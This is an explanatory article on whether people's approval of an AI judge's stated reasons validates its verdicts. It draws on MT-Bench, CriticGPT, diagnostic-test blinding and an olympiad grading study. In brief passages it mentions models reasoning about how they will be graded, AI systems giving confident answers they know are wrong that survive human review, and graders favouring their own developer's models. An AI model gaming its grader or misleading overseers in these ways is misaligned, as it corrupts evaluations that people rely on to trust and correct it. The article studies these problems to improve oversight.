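# Does human approval of an AI judge's stated reasons validate its verdicts?

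## AI judges, their stated reasons, and what it means to validate them

An AI judge is a language model asked to score an output, usually another model's, or to choose the better of two. Researchers also call it an LLM-as-a-judge, grader or autograder. The judge returns a verdict (the score or choice) and usually a rationale (a few sentences of reasons for the verdict). Developers often check the verdicts by asking people whether the rationales look reasonable, but it is not obvious how much people's approval proves about the verdicts.

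Developers use AI judges because the alternatives are crude, slow or expensive. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test, but it cannot mark an essay by matching words, because a good answer can be worded in many ways. Human graders can mark essays, but they are slow and expensive. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that in several tests one judge set-up matched non-expert human graders while using less than a thousandth of the time and money. They still urge developers to check a judge against domain experts before deploying it.

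### Kinds of judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three set-ups that remain in use. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, say from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a correct solution for the judge to compare the answers with.

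The number of pairs to compare grows quickly as models are added, from 15 pairs for 6 models to 190 for 20. Single scores avoid this problem, but they can miss a small difference between two good answers, and they may shift when a developer swaps one judge model for another. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences, and single scores with tasks that need an absolute number, such as marking schoolwork.

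Single scores usually come with a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or levels attached. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an example with a ten-point scale. The question is where statisticians decided to reinforce aircraft in the Second World War. An answer that says only "the areas with the least bullet holes" earns about 3 points. To earn 9 or 10, an answer must explain that aircraft hit in those places often did not come back. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) treats scoring with a rubric as a different task from comparing answers or rating their general quality, because the judge only assigns points against criteria that somebody else has fixed. A judge can also have both a rubric and a reference. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge receives the task, a reference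 solution and the candidate's answer, and separately marks each step of the standard form of a German legal opinion.

Zheng and colleagues wrote a typical pairwise prompt. They tell the model to act as an impartial judge, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and not to favour an answer for its position or length. They then ask for a short explanation comparing the two answers, followed by a verdict in a fixed format: A, B, or C for a tie. The question and the two answers come last, with markers showing where each begins and ends.

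A program can pick the letter out of the reply and count it without using the explanation. The explanation may still affect the verdict, since a language model writes its text in order and gives its reasons before the letter. In one of the published examples, GPT-4 judged two answers to a question about how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. It preferred the second, calling it relevant and detailed and the first repetitive. A reader can check those reasons against the answers, which is a large part of their appeal. Some judges give no reasons. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) told its judges to reply with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect".

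### Where a wrong judge does damage

The most familiar use of AI judges is in benchmarks. If the judge is wrong, the ranking of models may be wrong too, and people use these rankings to choose models.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that supply the reward signal for a model in training, label its data, or generate the preferences it learns from. Training pushes a model toward whatever scores well, so a judge that overrates confident wording will tend to produce a model that writes confidently. The model may also take the grader into account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", its term for a model reasoning in its written chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded.

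Safety tests also rely on AI judges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in an automated behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Claude Mythos 5. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, describes an investigator model that probes the model under test in 2,300 simulated sessions and a separate judge model that scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. A consistently biased judge could create or hide a slight difference between two models.

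### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The usual measure of a judge is agreement, which is how often two raters, here the judge and a person, give the same verdict. Suppose both mark 100 answers as good or bad, with these results.

| | Person: good | Person: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Judge: bad | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 86 + 6 = 92 answers, which sounds excellent. But most of the answers are good, and two raters who each said "good" nine times in ten at random would agree often too. They would both say "good" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both say "bad" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a chance agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

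κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This judge's kappa is only a little over 0.5 because, as the table shows, it passed four of the ten answers that the person called bad. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the person 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Published figures show the same effect. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 90.8% of items about whether an outcome was correct, but their kappa was only 0.45, which implies a chance agreement of about 83%. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge and human annotators agreed less often (86.7%), but kappa was higher (0.71). *EUDAIMONIA* also reports agreement among the annotators (88.9%, kappa 0.76), and without such a figure it is hard to say whether a judge's kappa of 0.71 is good or poor.

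A single kappa can hide large differences in agreement between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The judges' majority vote reached a kappa of 0.74 against the human consensus, but the values for separate criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

Chance does not explain every gap between agreement and kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human votes, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance. But with three possible verdicts and a chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure excludes the pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently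 includes them, so the two numbers describe different sets of items. Thakur and colleagues replaced kappa with Scott's pi, a similar correction, because of theoretical objections to kappa. They too criticise raw agreement, because judges that agreed with people more than 90% of the time could still give a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human one.

### Repeatability and validity

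A judge is repeatable if it returns the same verdict when it is given the same item again. It is valid if its verdicts measure the quality they are meant to measure. Repeatability is much easier to test because it needs no human labels.

A judge that always picked whichever answer came first would give perfectly repeatable verdicts, but they would be worthless. Norman and colleagues found a milder case of this problem in Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Over repeated runs, its verdicts scored 0.992 for consistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the highest among the judges they tested. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, its verdict changed on 19% of the items.

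*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for validity. A verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and it should change when an edit changes that quality. Most earlier work tested only the first condition, which a judge that always gave the same verdict would pass. In the study, seven AI judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, before and after small edits to the claims. Some edits only reworded a claim. Others broadened it, for example by changing "may improve performance in this basin" to a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach. The judges kept their verdicts under about 94% of the edits that should not have mattered, but changed them under only about 32% of the edits that should have changed them.

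Sometimes a judge gives wrong verdicts because it was asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of AI agents working in teams. The judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, so it penalized agents for correctly reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when the scoring followed the original rule, so agreement among them would not have shown that their verdicts were right.

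### Faithful and plausible rationales

Rationales have a similar pair of properties, faithfulness and plausibility. A rationale is faithful if it names the factors that produced the verdict, and plausible if readers find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) drew the distinction in these terms and pointed out that either property can occur without the other. Its example is a system with a separate component that writes explanations after the fact, imitating those people give. These explanations may be convincing, but nothing ties them to how the system made its decision.

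A judge that leans toward the first answer might write that the first answer is clearer and better organised. If that answer is fairly clear, readers will find the rationale plausible, but it is unfaithful because the order of the answers led to the verdict. "The first answer wins because it came first" would be faithful, but nobody would approve it. The verdict might be right in either case, since the first answer may happen to be better. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also separates these properties, defining plausibility as being convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

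Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. One proxy is to add a cue that is irrelevant to quality, such as a date or an author's name, and check whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the cue.

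*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes language models' explanations of their own answers as plausible by default, and suggests that training on human feedback may discourage faithful ones. In 2025, Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed studies of AI judges' explanations and found that some had measured coherence or stability, but none had measured faithfulness.

### Two ways of asking people about a judge

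Dubois and colleagues describe a fictional researcher, Florence, who grades 100 model answers by hand and wonders whether she can trust an AI judge to grade the rest. She runs the judge on the same 100 answers and compares its scores with hers. This is the independent-label check, where an independent label is a verdict that a person gives without seeing the judge's verdict or rationale. The comparison shows how often the judge's scores differ from Florence's and in which direction. In the story's simulated data, the judge gives lower scores than she does.

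The approval check requires less of people. The reviewer sees the item, the verdict and the rationale together, and says whether the reasoning is acceptable. Zheng and colleagues were already asking some of their human labellers this question in 2023. The resulting approval rate looks like an agreement rate but differs from one because the reviewer never gives a verdict of their own. Someone might accept the judge's reasons for preferring answer A, yet have chosen B if they had seen only the two answers. Kappa can't be computed without a second set of verdicts, and a reviewer who approves everything produces a rate of 100% however bad the judge is.

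In the social science terms that Chehbouni and colleagues use, the approval check tests face validity, which is whether the measurements look plausible. The independent-label check tests convergent validity, which is whether the measurements match another measurement of the same thing. Developers who run only the approval check and conclude that the judge works are relying on roughly the following inference.

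1. People read the judge's reasons and approve them.
2. Those reasons produced the verdict.
3. Good reasons make a right verdict.
4. So people can trust the verdicts.

Seeing the judge's output may change what reviewers think, which matters for step 1 because their approval counts as evidence only to the extent that the opinion is their own. People who have just read a verdict may drift toward it (anchoring) or accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias).

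Step 2 holds only if the stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they report what determined the verdict. If something else determined it, people have approved reasons that did not decide the verdict.

Step 3 needs the reasons to be good, but step 1 shows only that people approved them, and a reviewer who does not know the subject can approve a false reason. Approval helps validate verdicts only if people approve rationales for right verdicts more often than rationales for wrong ones. If they approve nine in ten rationales in both cases, their approval carries no information about which verdicts are right. Researchers can test this without settling step 2, since even an unfaithful rationale could help a reader catch a mistake if wrong verdicts tend to come with weak arguments.

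Step 4 also generalizes from a sample to everything the judge will grade. Reviewers may read a hundred rationales, but the judge then grades thousands of answers, including kinds that no reviewer saw.

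## The view that approving the reasons supports the verdicts

Supporters of the approval check can argue that reasons let people check verdicts they could not easily have reached on their own. On this view, a judge whose reasons hold up under many readings deserves more trust than one that returns only a letter or a number. This is more defensible than claiming that approval proves a verdict right. Zheng and colleagues count explainability as one of the two main advantages of AI judges, along with scalability.

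### Checking a flaw and finding one

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked for a Python function that opens files only from the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code, pointed out that an attacker could get past this check by giving another directory a similar name. A programmer who reads this criticism can quickly confirm it, because a file in "/safedir_old" would pass the check. Without the criticism, the same programmer might well have approved the code.

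Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built an earlier OpenAI project on this asymmetry. Their key assumption is that judging a criticism is easier than judging the work itself. They compare this to the theory of computation, where a proposed solution can be quick to check even if finding one takes a long search. In one of their artificial tasks, the model receives a logical formula made of many clauses and must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Finding values that work may be hard, but anyone who is pointed to a clause that fails can verify the failure at once.

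If the same holds for AI judges, a reader's approval can provide information that the reader could not have produced alone. Someone who would need an hour to grade a program might confirm in a minute that the judge has found a real bug in it.

The argument works best for unfavourable verdicts. If a judge fails a program because line 12 divides by zero, the reader can check that line. Checking a verdict that the program is "correct and well structured" means searching the whole program for bugs, which is the hard task again. Pairwise verdicts fall in between, since a reader can confirm the flaw named in answer B without learning whether answer A has a worse one. McAleese and colleagues expected similar difficulties with ordinary answers, where people may struggle to notice what a critique has missed or to check obscure claims. Partly for this reason, they had people plant known bugs in the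 code so that raters could see whether a critique had caught something real.

### Slips in unaided labels

Independent labels, the obvious alternative to approval, contain mistakes too. Saunders and colleagues asked people to list the flaws in short summaries. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could use, edit or ignore. In model-written summaries, people working alone found a flaw 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. People with the critiques found a flaw 78% of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9.

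Some of the extra criticism may have come from readers accepting bad suggestions. To test this, the researchers used summaries whose writers had deliberately planted a subtle flaw and recorded what it was. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The writers judged 73% of the readers' criticisms valid without help and 71% with it. Help therefore led readers to more real flaws without making their criticisms much less accurate.

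McAleese and colleagues extended the idea to code with CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed the code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review, yet CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to the short reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and to the difficulty of the bugs. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone. They also deleted many of the comments, so they were not simply accepting them all.

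They also used CriticGPT to check human labels, running it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

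The gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much reading a critique helps. The 24% comes only from answers that the model had flagged, which were probably worse than average. Some raters may also have marked an answer down because they deferred to the critique. Still, even the unaided second raters disagreed sharply with some "flawless" ratings, and at least some of the flaws in the 24% were probably real.

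Human records can also omit real flaws that nobody got round to addressing. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that AI coding agents reported in software projects with the bugs that maintainers fixed. Only about 7% of the agents' reports matched a fix, but a further check confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports as correct. A developer who treated the fixes as a complete answer key would have counted those correct reports as errors.

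This evidence concerns finding flaws, whereas many AI judges choose between two answers. Saunders and colleagues also tested critiques on that task, using the combined votes of five unaided people as the standard. Critiques written by humans made a single person's choices significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model brought only small gains that could have been noise, and the team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. Models have improved greatly since 2022, so the weak result is little guide to current critiques. It does show that critiques that help people find flaws may not help them choose the better answer.

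### False alarms

A critique can also persuade people of a flaw that does not exist. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did. Reviewers working with it invented fewer bugs than the model alone but more than people alone. McAleese and colleagues also found that models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones, and they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

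Later studies still find more false alarms from AI than from people. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) tested AI models on finding usability problems in screenshots. It found that 17% of Gemini's reports and 18% of ChatGPT's were false, against 0 to 14% for individual human inspectors. Gemini, for example, reported some aligned elements as misaligned. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined bug reports to open-source projects, some of which included a reproducer, meaning code or steps that should make the bug appear. Maintainers rejected 24% of the reproducers that were openly AI-generated and 5% of the others. The AI group had only 34 reproducers, and the study attributes many rejections of AI material to people giving the AI too little information about how the software was running.

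Reproducers are a favourable case for the approval view because a maintainer can run one and see whether the bug appears. Few rationales for an essay grade can be tested this way, so people may accept a false criticism because it sounds right, and it may mislead many of them in the same direction. McAleese and colleagues raise the possibility that critics remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. Averaging many labellers' judgements partly cancels out their independent errors, but not an error they all took from the same critique.

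OpenAI has since put AI review into everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems now produce more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. This approval rate suggests that developers find the comments useful, but it does not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz also names over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

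The approval view is persuasive partly because AI systems produce too much for people to label independently, and partly because the work is difficult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for much more capable systems, which uses AI to help with oversight rather than relying purely on humans. But it also describes the danger of an AI system giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong. Human approval would provide the least support for a verdict in that case. How much people gain from AI help also depends on what they see, which Google DeepMind researchers have tested in a study of fact-checking.

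### Contesting a verdict

An explained verdict is also easier to challenge. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared two answers for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The first answer was $115 and the second was $295. GPT-4 declared the second correct and wrote out its working, in which 100 + 90 + 90 came to 295. The right total is 280, so both answers were wrong. If GPT-4 had returned only the letter B, a reader would have had to solve the problem to find the mistake, but with the working shown, the reader only has to add three numbers.

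The same is true for a student who disputes a grade or a developer whose model has scored badly. Either can show that a particular claim in the rationale is false, which is more useful than complaining that the score seems low. If people with a strong interest in finding mistakes read the rationales and find few, that is some evidence for the verdicts.

Under this argument, approval counts for much less when readers have no reason to look hard. An approval rate includes reviewers who click "reasonable" without doing the addition, and counts them the same as those who do it. Some mistakes also can't be seen in the rationale. If a judge overlooks a serious error in an essay, its reasons may all be true, and a reader can contest the grade only by finding the error independently.

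### The MT-Bench follow-up

Zheng and colleagues collected both independent votes and approval in 2023. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes comparing answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench. For each vote, a labeller saw a question and answers from two unnamed models, and chose the better answer or a tie. The labellers' instructions were much like those in GPT-4's prompt. For some questions, such as those in mathematics, they could also see a reference solution.

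The votes supported GPT-4 as a judge. On the first question of each conversation, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a labeller 85% of the time, while two labellers agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. The figures without ties are the source of the often repeated result that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other.

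A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other simply by siding with the majority, as explained in the paper's appendix. If three labellers vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of labellers agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three labellers. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote 85% of the time and a single labeller did so 90% of the time, but the majority included the labeller's own vote, which gave the labeller an advantage.

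In the follow-up, labellers whose votes differed from GPT-4's saw its explanation under the notice, "Here is a judgment that disagrees with your choice. Is it reasonable?" They answered by pressing one of three buttons. Zheng and colleagues report that labellers called the judgement reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

| Button | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
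| Reasonable; I still keep my choice | 41% |
| Reasonable; I want to change my choice | 34% |
| Wrong judgment | 25% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's judgements may help people to judge better. The example in their screenshot makes this plausible. The task was to write four headlines about a bio-energy discovery while handling the ethical dilemmas with care. According to GPT-4's explanation, none of the headlines in one of the two answers mentions the ethics. A labeller could easily have overlooked this and can confirm it by reading four lines. Supporters can also point out that labellers seldom rejected GPT-4's judgements outright. With ties included, labellers and GPT-4 differed on about a third of the votes, and labellers called a quarter of those judgements wrong, or roughly one judgement in twelve overall.

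The same figures can also be read less favourably. In 41% of the disagreements, people approved GPT-4's reasons but kept the opposite verdict. The follow-up included only cases in which the labeller had disagreed with GPT-4 before seeing its explanation, yet labellers approved its reasons in 75% of them. A developer who saw only that approval rate could not tell that the labellers had initially disagreed with GPT-4 in every case.

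A supporter can reply that many MT-Bench questions are open-ended. A labeller may agree with GPT-4 that answer A is more detailed and still prefer B because it is shorter. Approval would then show that the verdict is defensible, which may be all anyone can ask in matters of taste. But this reply does not work for mathematics problems, where accepting the case for one answer and choosing another usually means that someone has made a mistake. The published percentages combine all the questions, so they do not show how often this happened on mathematics problems.

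The 34% who were willing to change their votes are also hard to interpret. They may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have deferred to a fluent explanation. Some of the 41% may have been reluctant to take back a vote they had just cast. Telling these possibilities apart would require questions with known answers, or a control group that read equally fluent arguments for the wrong answer, and the follow-up had neither. It also never showed an explanation to labellers who already agreed with GPT-4, so it could not test whether reading one would lead them to change their votes.

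Zheng and colleagues do not say how many disagreements the percentages cover, or whether they calculated agreement before or after labellers changed their votes. If they calculated it afterwards, and labellers changed 34% of the votes that differed from GPT-4's, an agreement of 85% would have been about 77% before the changes.

### Approval and independent scores from the same experts

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, a more recent benchmark study, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) asked experts both for their own scores and for their opinion of the judge's scores. The benchmark's 615 questions come from business school cases, and its checklists are based on the instructors' solutions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether an answer meets each checklist item, and the score is the share of items met.

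To validate the judge, three people with experience grading business cases each wrote a checklist from the question and the instructor's solution, then read a model's answer and scored it against that checklist. They then saw the automated checklist and the judge's score with its reasoning, which they rated acceptable, mainly acceptable or unacceptable. Finally, they compared the judge's score with their own. Because they had scored the answer first, the judge could not influence their scores.

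The reported results come from ten answers that all three experts assessed, so there were at most 30 ratings. The experts rated 96% of the judge's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of the comparisons they preferred the judge's score or considered it equivalent to their own. The Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' scores was 0.54, where 1 means that they ranked the answers in the same order and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. The judge and the experts therefore tended to rank answers similarly, but with many differences.

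The experts often approved scores that were far from their own. Only 40% of their scores came within ten percentage points of the judge's, and the judge's scores were 6.4 points higher on average. The experts rejected only one of the judge's scores, so in at least half of their ratings they must have accepted a score more than ten points from their own. The one score they rejected was for an answer that they had scored anywhere from 0% to 100%.

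That range also supports the judge's defenders. The experts' scores came within ten points of each other only 47% of the time, not much more often than they came that close to the judge's. If experienced graders differ this much, a low correlation with their scores may partly reflect their own inconsistency, and an expert who accepts a different score may recognise that other standards are possible. In that case, the approval rate shows that the experts did not find the judge's grading absurd. It cannot show that the grading was accurate, because an expert who would accept a wide range of scores will accept many wrong ones too. A stricter check would compare the judge's reasons with reasons people had written independently.

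Ten answers are also too few to support a firm conclusion. Even 30 independent pairs of scores would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.75 around a correlation of 0.54, and repeated scores of the same ten answers provide less information. The high approval rate does not make up for the small sample, because it comes from the same answers.

Patel and colleagues write that their results "do not establish exact agreement" between the judge and the experts, but support using the judge to follow relative progress across models and subjects. A judge can be somewhat lenient for that purpose if it is equally lenient to every model. When they graded three models' answers with three different judges, all three judges ranked the models in the same order overall, but they produced identical rankings on only 35% of individual questions. The benchmark therefore supports comparing average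 scores more than trusting the grade on any one answer, even though the experts approved nearly all the individual grades they saw.

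## The view that only independent agreement counts

The experts in Patel and colleagues' study wrote down their own scores before approving the judge's. Without that record, the researchers could not have seen that the experts approved scores far from their own. On the strictest view of validation, only the experts' own scores tested the judge, and their approvals added nothing.

The argument applies to measurement in general. A cook can check a doubtful kitchen thermometer against a second one. But if the cook first adjusts the second to match the first, the two will agree however wrong the first is, and even a partial adjustment will hide some of the error. Reading an AI judge's verdict and reasons before forming an opinion may similarly shift a person's opinion toward the verdict, and the approval rate does not show by how much. A label assigned independently, before the person sees the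 judge's output, avoids this problem.

### The same rule in medicine

Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem when evaluating diagnostic tests. They compare the test, called the index test, with the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the disease, called the reference standard. When developers validate an AI judge, the judge is the index test and the human verdict is the reference standard.

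Diagnostic review bias can arise when the person interpreting the reference standard already knows the result of the index test, the test being evaluated. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that a positive result may lead that person to search harder for signs of disease. They cite a 1975 study that compared ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins, for detecting blood clots. The study did not indicate that anyone had read the X-rays independently of the ultrasound results, so a doctor who knew that the ultrasound was positive might have seen a clot in an unclear X-ray.

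Incorporation bias arises when the test being evaluated forms part of the reference standard it is compared against. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, a critique of research on police drug tests, illustrates this with a hypothetical study of whether a hand X-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. The surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the X-ray influences the outcome it is supposed to predict.

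An approval check is open to both biases because the reviewer knows the verdict and is assessing the judge's own reasons. Hiding the verdict but showing the rationale would achieve little, since the rationale usually reveals the verdict.

Medical guidelines cover this point explicitly. QUADAS-2, a checklist for assessing studies of diagnostic tests that appears in NICE's *Methodology checklist*, includes the question of whether the reference results were "interpreted without knowledge of the results of the index test". The University of Bristol now recommends a revised version, QUADAS-3, released in February 2026. The EQUATOR Network's *STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* includes an item for reporting whether the people assessing the reference standard had access to the index test results. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies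 using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which adapts STARD for AI-based medical tests, keeps this item.

### How large the bias is

Researchers often measure these biases with the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease, divided by the odds among people without it, so a test that does no better than chance has a ratio of 1. If a test is right for 90% of people in each group, the odds are 9 to 1 in the first and 1 to 9 in the second, which gives a ratio of 81.

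Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) examined 487 studies of medical tests to see which design flaws were associated with higher odds ratios. The ratio was 1.4 times as high in studies with incorporation bias (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.8) and 1.1 times as high in studies without full blinding (0.8 to 1.6), so both results are compatible with no effect. Even if the factor of 1.4 were exact, it would make a test that is right 90% of the time look right about 91% of the time. An earlier analysis by Lijmer and colleagues, which Pavlou and colleagues also report, found a factor of 1.3 for lack of blinding (1.0 to 1.9).

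Westwood, Whiting and Kleijnen (2005), in *How does study quality affect the results of a diagnostic meta-analysis?*, found a larger effect for one test, which uses a microscope to detect bacteria in children's urine. Across 22 studies, the odds ratio was 3.0 times as high (interval 1.6 to 5.5) where incorporation bias was present, which would make the 90% test look about 94% accurate. But they tested many features on few studies, and they call their results hypothesis-generating.

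Most of these effects are small or uncertain, as a defender of approval checks could fairly point out. But the data are also weak. Only 24 of the 487 studies had incorporation bias, and 216 did not report whether they used blinding. Rutjes and colleagues warn against ignoring a design flaw just because their model found no significant effect.

Medical results may also understate the problem for AI judges. Deciding whether an essay's grade is "reasonable" leaves much more room for opinion than some medical reference standards, such as whether bacteria grow in a dish. Experiments in which people label items with and without an AI suggestion are therefore a better guide to the size of the bias.

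Statistics cannot easily correct for a lack of independence afterwards. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviewed studies in traditional Chinese medicine that tested whether the appearance of a patient's tongue indicates particular syndromes. The standards for diagnosing those syndromes included, or may have included, the tongue's appearance. The review concludes that "no meta-analytic adjustment can restore the missing independence".

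### A simple model of deference

Suppose that people labelling on their own would agree with the judge on a share *p* of items. When they see the judge's output first, they defer to it on a share *d* of the items where they would otherwise have disagreed. The measured agreement is then

m = p + (1 − p)d.

Suppose *p* is 0.70 and *d* is 0.34, the share of dissenting labellers in the MT-Bench follow-up who were willing to change their votes. Measured agreement then rises from 0.70 to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.80, although the judge has not improved. If the judge gives each of two possible verdicts half the time, Cohen's kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.60.

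The 0.70 is invented, so these numbers are not an estimate for any real judge. People who have already voted may also be less likely to defer to the judge than people who see its opinion first.

The same measured agreement can come from very different judges:

| Agreement without seeing the output (*p*) | Deference (*d*) | Measured agreement (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
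| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

When the two verdicts are equally common, the judge in the last row is no more accurate than a coin toss. Labelling more items would make the 0.80 figure more precise but would not show which row is true.

Deference also inflates the scores of bad judges more than those of good ones, because bad judges have more disagreements to turn into agreements. With *d* at 0.34, judges whose true agreement is 0.90 and 0.60 would appear to score 0.93 and 0.74. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to about 20.

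A developer who knew *d* could calculate *p* as (m − d) / (1 − d). But to estimate *d*, the developer would need labels from people who had not seen the judge's output, and those labels would give *p* directly.

The formula also covers people who change their minds because the judge pointed out a real mistake. If that were the only reason anyone switched, their labels would improve, and 0.80 would describe the judge better than 0.70.

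### The 2025 Math Olympiad study

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, showed how much independent marking can reveal. They gave eleven AI models four attempts at each of the six problems in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest that requires full proofs. The four human markers had each been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently gave each solution a mark out of seven, using a marking scheme written in advance.

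The researchers then asked three models to mark the same solutions. Each received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked answer. The table gives average totals out of 42 for four of the eleven models, and the mean for all eleven.

| Author of the proofs | Human markers | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
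| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 19.5 |
| Mean of all eleven | 4.6 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while the human markers gave them 0.9. According to Petrov and colleagues, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini often awarded points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning.

The o3-mini grader also ranked the models badly. It gave its highest score to QwQ, which the human markers had placed near the bottom, and ranked the human markers' top model ninth of eleven. The researchers suspect QwQ benefited from often writing simpler solutions, which were easier for the graders to follow.

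The third grader, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks but favoured models made by OpenAI, its own developer, giving them 41% more points than the human graders did. Without the human marks, nobody could have told whether o4-mini was biased or OpenAI's models had written better proofs.

The human marking was not fully blind. The team added five models later, including the four that scored best, and the markers may have known which of these models wrote each proof. But the most inflated scores went to models from the first, anonymous batch, so the markers' possible knowledge of the later models cannot explain the main result.

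Petrov and colleagues did not ask anyone to approve the graders' reasons. Their study therefore shows what comparison with independent marks can reveal, but not that people checking the reasons would have missed it. An expert reading o3-mini's comments on a proof might well have objected to them.

### Proof grading in 2026

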